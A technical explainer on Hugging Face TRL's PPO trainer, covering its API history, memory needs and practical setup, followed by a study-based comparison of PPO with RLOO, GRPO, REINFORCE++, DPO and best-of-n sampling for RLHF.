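Users of TRL's original PPO trainer had to write the training loop themselves. The example loop in its old documentation samples answers, computes their rewards and passes both to the trainer for an update. The reward could come from any code that produced a number.

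In June 2024, Hugging Face introduced a second trainer, PPOv2. Hugging Face's *pypi trl 0.9.3*, the notes for that release, call it experimental and closer to OpenAI's implementation. Version 0.11, later that year, marked the old trainer for removal, which Hugging Face justified by the need for a consistent interface across the library. In version 0.12, Hugging Face deleted the old trainer and gave its name, PPOTrainer, to the new one. A script written for the old trainer could therefore still find a PPOTrainer, but it failed because almost everything else was different:

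| | Original trainer | Current trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | The user writes it | The trainer runs it |
| Reward | Any number that the user's code produces | The score of a reward model |
| Critic | An extra output on the policy | A separate model |
| Default learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Default KL coefficient | 0.2 at first, then adjusted to reach a target divergence | 0.05, fixed |

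Someone who rewrote the script but relied on the default settings would also have trained a different model, because the default learning rate had fallen by almost 80% and the KL coefficient started at a quarter of its old value. The separate critic also made PPO need more memory, about 128 GB more when all the models have 8 billion parameters.

The next big change came in late 2025, when version 0.26 moved the PPO trainer and several others to the experimental part of the library, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. The others included the trainer for KTO, a method that learns from answers marked only as good or bad. Users had to change the line of code that imports these trainers. Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* notes that most such moves had taken effect by version 0.29, so the step from there to 1.0 was small.

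Some of the trainers moved in 2025 have since returned to the stable part. Hugging Face named KTO as a candidate in March 2026, and it was stable by August. Hugging Face didn't name PPO as a candidate, and its August documentation still marks the PPO trainer as experimental.

Hugging Face gives no reason in the release notes for moving PPO. Its general rule is to weigh how many people use a method against how much work it takes to maintain, which suggests that the PPO trainer has too few users to justify that work. The move doesn't mean that the code is wrong.

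A team can keep its PPO code running by installing exact versions of TRL and the libraries it depends on, but it may have to update them to train a newly released model. The team could instead copy the trainer into its own project, which is fairly practical because TRL's maintainers prefer to repeat code in each trainer rather than spread it across shared components.

### What the usage figures count

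The announcement of TRL 1.0 compares the library with eight others. This table gives part of the comparison, which reflects Hugging Face's own judgement except for the last two rows:

| | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up burden | Low (one GPU, standard software) | High (needs Ray) | Very high (needs Ray and a generation engine) |
| Semantic versioning | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Scale | Several machines, but can't split single layers across GPUs by itself | Large scale with Ray, DeepSpeed and vLLM | Tested with 671 billion parameters |
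| Downloads per month | 3.0 million | 3,600 | 101,600 |
| Stars on GitHub | 17,800 | 9,200 | 20,200 |

The set-up ratings are plausible, since Ray is another system that a beginner has to learn. But OpenRLHF also normally uses a separate generation engine, so it isn't clear why verl's set-up burden is rated a grade higher. The comparison is also generous to TRL. It gives TRL full marks for reinforcement learning, listing PPO first among the methods, and full marks for a stable interface, but doesn't mention that the stability promise excludes PPO.

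TRL is popular, with three million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many people run PPO. The Python package index counts downloads of the whole package, which includes the PPO code even for someone who wants only SFT. Installing a tool built on TRL can also add to the count, as can automated tests and rented cloud machines, which may reinstall the library each time they start.

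Downloads seem to be an unreliable measure of use. The verl library has more stars than TRL but about a thirtieth of the downloads. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't count users either, but such a large difference is probably partly due to how people install each library.

Hugging Face publishes no usage figures for individual trainers, but its teaching material gives a rough idea of its priorities. Its *Examples* page lists 13 notebooks, which combine code and explanation in interactive documents. Eight are about GRPO, five are about SFT and none is about PPO. Two of the 40 scripts in the main list are for PPO. GRPO users can also copy settings for more than ten published methods from the *Paper Index*. These counts don't measure demand directly, but a newcomer to PPO will find much less help than a newcomer to GRPO.

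### From choosing a reward model to a first PPO run

A small team can skip SFT by starting with a public chat model, and skip collecting preferences by downloading a reward model. The team first has to choose which two to combine. TRL's PPO trainer accepts only one tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens, so both models have to use the same numbering. In 2024 Hugging Face removed a similar restriction from its trainer for online DPO, a version of DPO that uses newly generated answers, but the PPO trainer still has no setting for a second tokenizer.

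A policy based on Llama 3.1 could use the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which is also based on Llama 3.1. This restriction is less of a drawback because Malik and colleagues got much worse results from PPO when the two models came from different base models.

If no suitable reward model exists, the team can train one with the stable trainer. The code is short, so most of the work is collecting and checking the preference pairs.

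#### Fitting the models into memory

The next obstacle is hardware, and LoRA is the usual way to save memory. But the PPO trainer's LoRA setting applies only to the policy, according to Hugging Face, so the critic still trains in full unless the team adapts it separately. These estimates use the previous section's assumptions, with all four models the same size and LoRA training 1% as many parameters as the original model has:

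| Parameters in each model | Full training | LoRA for the policy | LoRA for the policy and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36 GB | 22 GB | 8 GB |
| 8 billion | 288 GB | 177 GB | 67 GB |

Generation and the intermediate results of training need memory on top of this. One 80 GB GPU is therefore enough for a first experiment with 1-billion-parameter models. With 8-billion-parameter models, a team still needs at least three such GPUs under the ordinary LoRA setting. A smaller reward model and critic would reduce the memory needed, if they use the policy's tokenizer.

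#### Running the examples

The team can now install TRL and run the test command that Hugging Face provides. The command uses one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy, the starting point and a dummy reward model, and trains on 10,000 answers. The reward model has learned nothing about preferences, so its scores are meaningless and the test shows only that the software runs. The script is in TRL's code repository, and the team should download the copy that matches its installed version of TRL, because experimental code can change in any release.

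Old tutorials can easily mislead users. In June 2026, Hugging Face still linked to two of its own guides from 2023, one on training LLaMA with RLHF and one on training a 20-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. Both predate the current PPO trainer, so their PPO code needs rewriting. The second is also misleading about how much memory PPO needs today.

Repeating the summarisation benchmark is a better second step than going straight to chat, because it has a known result. On a single GPU, the team can match Huang and colleagues' batch size by raising the number of gradient accumulation steps from 4 to 32, so the software processes more answers before each update. The run will be slow, because the PPO trainer has to generate a million summaries without vLLM.

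#### Moving to chat

For chat, the team has to replace the prompts and raise the maximum answer length from its default of 53 tokens. A team that forgets to raise the limit can spot the mistake in the log, where the count of end markers will be low because the software is cutting most answers short. With the recommended penalty for unfinished answers turned on, almost every answer would then lose a point, so the policy would learn very little from the penalty.

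The team will probably get stuck deciding whether the run is working. Hugging Face advises that the reward after the KL penalty should keep rising. That is a useful first check, but the reward also rose in Huang and colleagues' two failed runs. The team therefore needs a separate test of quality, and TRL's example commands don't include one for the team's own users and prompts.

In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert calls reinforcement learning the most complex part of RLHF but adds that the data usually matters most for success. A ready-made trainer removes much of the programming, but the team still has to choose the prompts, reward model and evaluation.

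Hugging Face acknowledges that people too often judge training by rising curves and a few samples that look better. It plans for TRL to detect problems such as collapse and over-optimisation automatically, and to print warnings that suggest what to change. Beginners could follow these directly, and so could AI agents that run training for a team. Its examples include warnings when a GPU's memory is mostly unused and when too many updates hit the clipping limits. Such warnings could prevent many wasted runs, although neither of these two would reveal over-optimisation.

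## PPO compared with simpler methods

Teams can use preference data without every part of PPO. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), GRPO and REINFORCE++ don't use a critic. DPO doesn't use one either, and it also doesn't need a separate reward model or sample new answers. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy.

| Method | Reward model | Critic | When it samples answers | What it compares each answer with |
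|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | During training | The critic's prediction |
| REINFORCE++ | Yes | No | During training | The average of the whole batch |
| RLOO | Yes | No | During training, at least two per prompt | The average of the other answers to the prompt |
| GRPO | Yes | No | During training, at least two per prompt | The average of all the answers to the prompt |
| DPO | No | No | Never | The other answer in the preference pair |
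| Best-of-n | Yes | No | When a user asks something | The other n − 1 answers |

Qi and colleagues count GRPO as a variant of PPO because it keeps the clipping rule. Here, PPO means only the version with a critic.

### Replacing the critic with other answers

REINFORCE is a plain policy gradient algorithm from 1992 that uses a baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to RLHF in *Back to Basics* (2024) by treating the whole answer as one action. The reward R is the answer's score minus its KL penalty, and every token gets the same advantage, R − b. The baseline b can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far in training.

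RLOO has a better baseline. The policy writes k answers to the same prompt, and the software compares each answer with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

The policy samples the answers independently, so an answer can't affect its own baseline. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of these methods, notes that this estimate of the advantage is unbiased.

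GRPO uses the average of the whole group, including the answer itself. In its original form, it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

REINFORCE++ calculates the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch instead, so it can work with one answer per prompt. It keeps PPO's clipping.

Suppose that the policy writes four answers to the prompt about tomorrow's presentation. Answers A and B score 1.5 and 0.5 as before, and the other two score 1.0 and −1.0. The table ignores the KL penalty and assumes that the whole batch has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0:

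| Score | RLOO | GRPO without the division | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.07 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.50 |
| −1.0 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.60 | −1.50 |

For answer A, RLOO's baseline is (0.5 + 1.0 − 1.0) / 3 = 0.17. RLOO's advantages are always k/(k − 1) times GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation. Here that factor is 4/3, so these two columns differ only in scale.

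Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the four scores were 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, GRPO would still give advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, although the reward model gave the answers nearly equal scores. With a learned reward, such small differences may be mostly error.

REINFORCE++ gives all four answers a negative advantage because this prompt's scores are low for the batch. The low scores may not reflect the answers' quality, since Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's overall score level arbitrary. The gradient is still roughly right on average, but noisier. A group baseline cancels any constant that the reward model adds to a prompt's scores, and a critic can learn to predict that constant.

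### How DPO avoids a separate reward model

With two answers per prompt, RLOO raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the difference between their scores. DPO also increases the probability of one answer relative to another, but it takes both from the preference data and needs no scores.

Its loss follows in two steps from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective. The first step takes the formula for that policy and solves it for the reward:

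r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward, namely the one for which it would be optimal. The second step puts this implied reward, with the policy in training as π*, into the Bradley-Terry loss. Both answers share the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The software needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs to compute this formula, and training looks much like supervised fine-tuning.

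At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. In the running example, the reward model scored answer A one point above answer B. To match that gap with β = 0.1, DPO has to raise A's log-ratio 10 above B's, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 22,000.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It is the same whether A's rises to 5 and B's falls to −5, or A's falls to −5 and B's falls to −15. In the second case, the policy has become 148 times less likely to give the preferred answer, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared.

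Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove this weakness formally in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They show that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some solutions that minimise the DPO loss can't be found by PPO. In their counterexample, the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and an uncompared third answer 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't produce that policy, because the reference model gives the third answer zero probability.

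Language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the proof shows what can happen but not how often. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It generates n answers and gives the user the one the reward model scores highest. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.8 above it. The method has almost nothing to tune, but each reply takes n times as much compute to generate, whereas PPO adds compute only during training.

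Ivison, Wang and colleagues found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that best-of-n gained more from a better reward model than PPO did. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average gain from best-of-n over the SFT model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, while the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The two averages cover different tests.

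A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the best answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. Ahmadian's team tested this approach under the name RAFT. With four answers per prompt, RAFT's average win rate over three experiments was 59.5%, against 61.9% for RLOO. RLOO reached 61.3% with only two answers per prompt, probably because it also learns from the answers that RAFT discards.

### Three comparisons from 2024

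Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the results with the datasets' own reference answers:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average tokens, Llama dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
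| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

They concluded that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF. The second and third rows suggest a narrower conclusion. PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping still has a critic, and it came within 3 points of REINFORCE in every experiment, so a learned baseline was about as good as a running average. Most of PPO's deficit on dialogue came from its other settings. The main cause was probably λ, because removing the clipping made little difference in a separate test.

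Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on the same dialogue data, and in comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's answers were also more helpful than DPO's on a second dataset, about safety.

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO more broadly, using a 13-billion-parameter model, five preference datasets and 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, and 0.7 on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 1.3 higher on reasoning and 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but only because DPO had made the model much less safe on one dataset, Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, the two methods were almost equal on safety.

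The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO side by side

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, September 2025) provides a more recent comparison. It mainly tests whether chat models improve if they write out their reasoning before they answer. Its 40 training runs, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, include ordinary RLHF runs without reasoning.

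All the runs used about 7,500 prompts from real users and the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 2024. PPO and GRPO both sampled eight answers per prompt, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. DPO used preference pairs made from the starting model's own answers, ranked by the reward model, which is not the usual version of the method. It did not sample new answers during training.

The table gives the average score over three chat benchmarks for the runs without reasoning. Averages can be negative because one of the benchmarks, WildBench, is scored from −100 to 100.

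| Starting point | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, after SFT | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen base, after SFT | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama Instruct, after SFT | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen Instruct, after SFT | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Llama base, no SFT | −28.4 | −24.0 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen base, no SFT | −19.8 | 0.9 | −22.0 | 23.5 |

GRPO beat PPO in five of these six settings, and in all six when the models reasoned first. PPO beat DPO everywhere except on the Qwen base model without SFT, where PPO left the model slightly worse than before.

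This is good evidence that strong chat results don't require a critic, but weaker evidence that critics do harm. Bhaskar and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively, and a new critic has little time to become accurate in 120 training steps. The table also has only one result per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

GRPO scored below both PPO and DPO on some tests. On the Qwen base model after SFT, it scored 60.9 for creative writing, against 69.7 for PPO and 70.5 for DPO. On the Llama Instruct model, scores on a test of following strict instructions, such as avoiding commas, fell from 70.8 after SFT to 62.5 with PPO and 61.2 with GRPO, while DPO scored 71.2. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether an answer follows such instructions. A method that optimises the reward harder therefore loses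 more of the abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

Newer comparisons often omit PPO. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) trained two models on dialogue prompts with a learned reward, but compared only methods without a critic. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average reward rose from 4.71 to 5.94 with RLOO, 6.36 with GRPO and 7.12 with DAPO. These scores come from the same reward model used in training, so they measure how well each method optimises the reward rather than how good the answers are.

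### Why the results conflict

PPO's results differ most between the two 2024 studies that used Anthropic's dialogue data. In both, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO won 62% of these comparisons in Ahmadian and colleagues' study and 55% in Xu and colleagues', with another 21% tied. PPO won 32% in Ahmadian and colleagues' study and 57% in Xu and colleagues'. The models and evaluation prompts differed somewhat, but DPO's similar results suggest that the gap for PPO came mainly from how each team ran it.

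Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and only two for PPO, but this doesn't explain the result, because they ended up using the same rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, for every method. This was the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have suited PPO better.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO's settings mattered much more for programming than for dialogue. They started from a basic version with batches of 64, then normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and slowly moved the reference model towards the policy. On introductory programming problems, where tests supplied the reward, these changes raised the success rate from 18.0% to 44.4%. The SFT model solved 38.6%, far more than basic PPO. On dialogue, the same changes raised an independent reward model's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611.

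The quality of the reward model can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their GRPO run on the Llama base model with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, the chat average fell from 32.1 to 8.8, barely above the 7.1 from before reinforcement learning. A comparison therefore favours ordinary DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, if the reward model is poor, and favours PPO and GRPO if it is strong and trained on extra data.

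Training on fresh answers from the model itself also helps. Ordinary DPO learns from pairs that other models may have written, and Xu and colleagues found it very sensitive to the difference between those answers and the model's own. On their safety dataset, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when starting from a model trained on unrelated examples. Fine-tuning that model on safe answers first raised the rate to 71.8%, and then removing pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model.

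They then tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, but they were much less helpful than PPO's. On the dialogue data, iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. Much of PPO's advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from training on the policy's own answers, as RLOO and GRPO also do.

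Finally, the judges may favor longer answers. In the Llama dialogue experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the more helpful answer, and PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a sentence. Their shortness may largely explain PPO's low win rate. Length can't explain the whole ranking, because RLOO beat DPO with answers little more than half as long. In Bhaskar and colleagues' runs, GRPO made the Llama base model's answers 166 words longer on average and added about seven bullet points to each. Two of their three chat benchmarks correct for length or style, which reduces the problem. But all these comparisons rely on automatic judges and benchmarks, and none shows which method's answers people would prefer.

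### The case for keeping the critic

A critic can give different tokens different credit. Suppose that an answer to the presentation prompt opens with excellent advice and ends with an insult. The critic predicts a score of 1.0 at the start and 1.6 after the opening, but the finished answer scores only 0.4. Treating each half as a single step, and comparing with a group that averages 1.0, the advantages are:

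| Method | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Group average | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Only PPO with a low λ encourages the good opening, while the group methods discourage both halves of the answer equally. Averaging over many answers corrects this, because good openings also appear in answers that score well, but it requires more samples.

Hwang and Kim show that, at least in mathematics, some parts of an answer can matter much more than others. They cut off a model's solutions after three quarters of their length and had the model write 32 new endings for each. For 92.9% of the solutions that were originally correct, at least 80% of the new endings were correct too, so the last quarter rarely decided the result. An accurate critic would give those late tokens little credit or blame. Hwang and Kim's method instead has no critic and trains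 on only a randomly chosen opening part of each answer, with weights that correct for the omission. On two text generation tasks, it cut training time for an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.3 hours with DAPO to 4.4, but the reward was slightly lower.

PPO also needs only one answer per prompt. A batch of 1,024 answers can therefore cover 1,024 different prompts, compared with 128 for a method that samples eight answers per prompt. This matters most when each answer takes a lot of time or compute, as when an agent works on a task for hours, or when a prompt can't be repeated, as in a conversation with a live user.

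### The case for dropping it

In ordinary chat training, answers are fairly short, the reward model scores only the finished answer, and sampling several answers is easy. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a critic has little noise to remove in this setting, because the policy starts as a capable language model. After the first token of an answer, their Llama SFT model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely next token and over 90% to the top 16. In their PPO tests, the reward rose steadily as they increased λ from 0 to 1, which reduces reliance on the critic's forecasts. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which suggests updates were already small.

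Dropping the critic also saves 44% of the memory in a setup with four equal models and removes several settings, including the critic's learning rate, its starting weights, the limit on its updates and λ. GRPO adds settings for the group size and whether to divide by the standard deviation. Lambert writes that developers can tune many of these algorithms to fit a given task.

The critic's main advantage is that it can assign credit to individual tokens. This advantage is greatest when λ is well below 1, but the critic's errors also affect the policy most at those values, and many teams avoid them. Several recent runs used λ = 1, where the critic serves mostly as a baseline. For chat, scoring a few extra answers to the same prompt can provide a baseline without training a second model.
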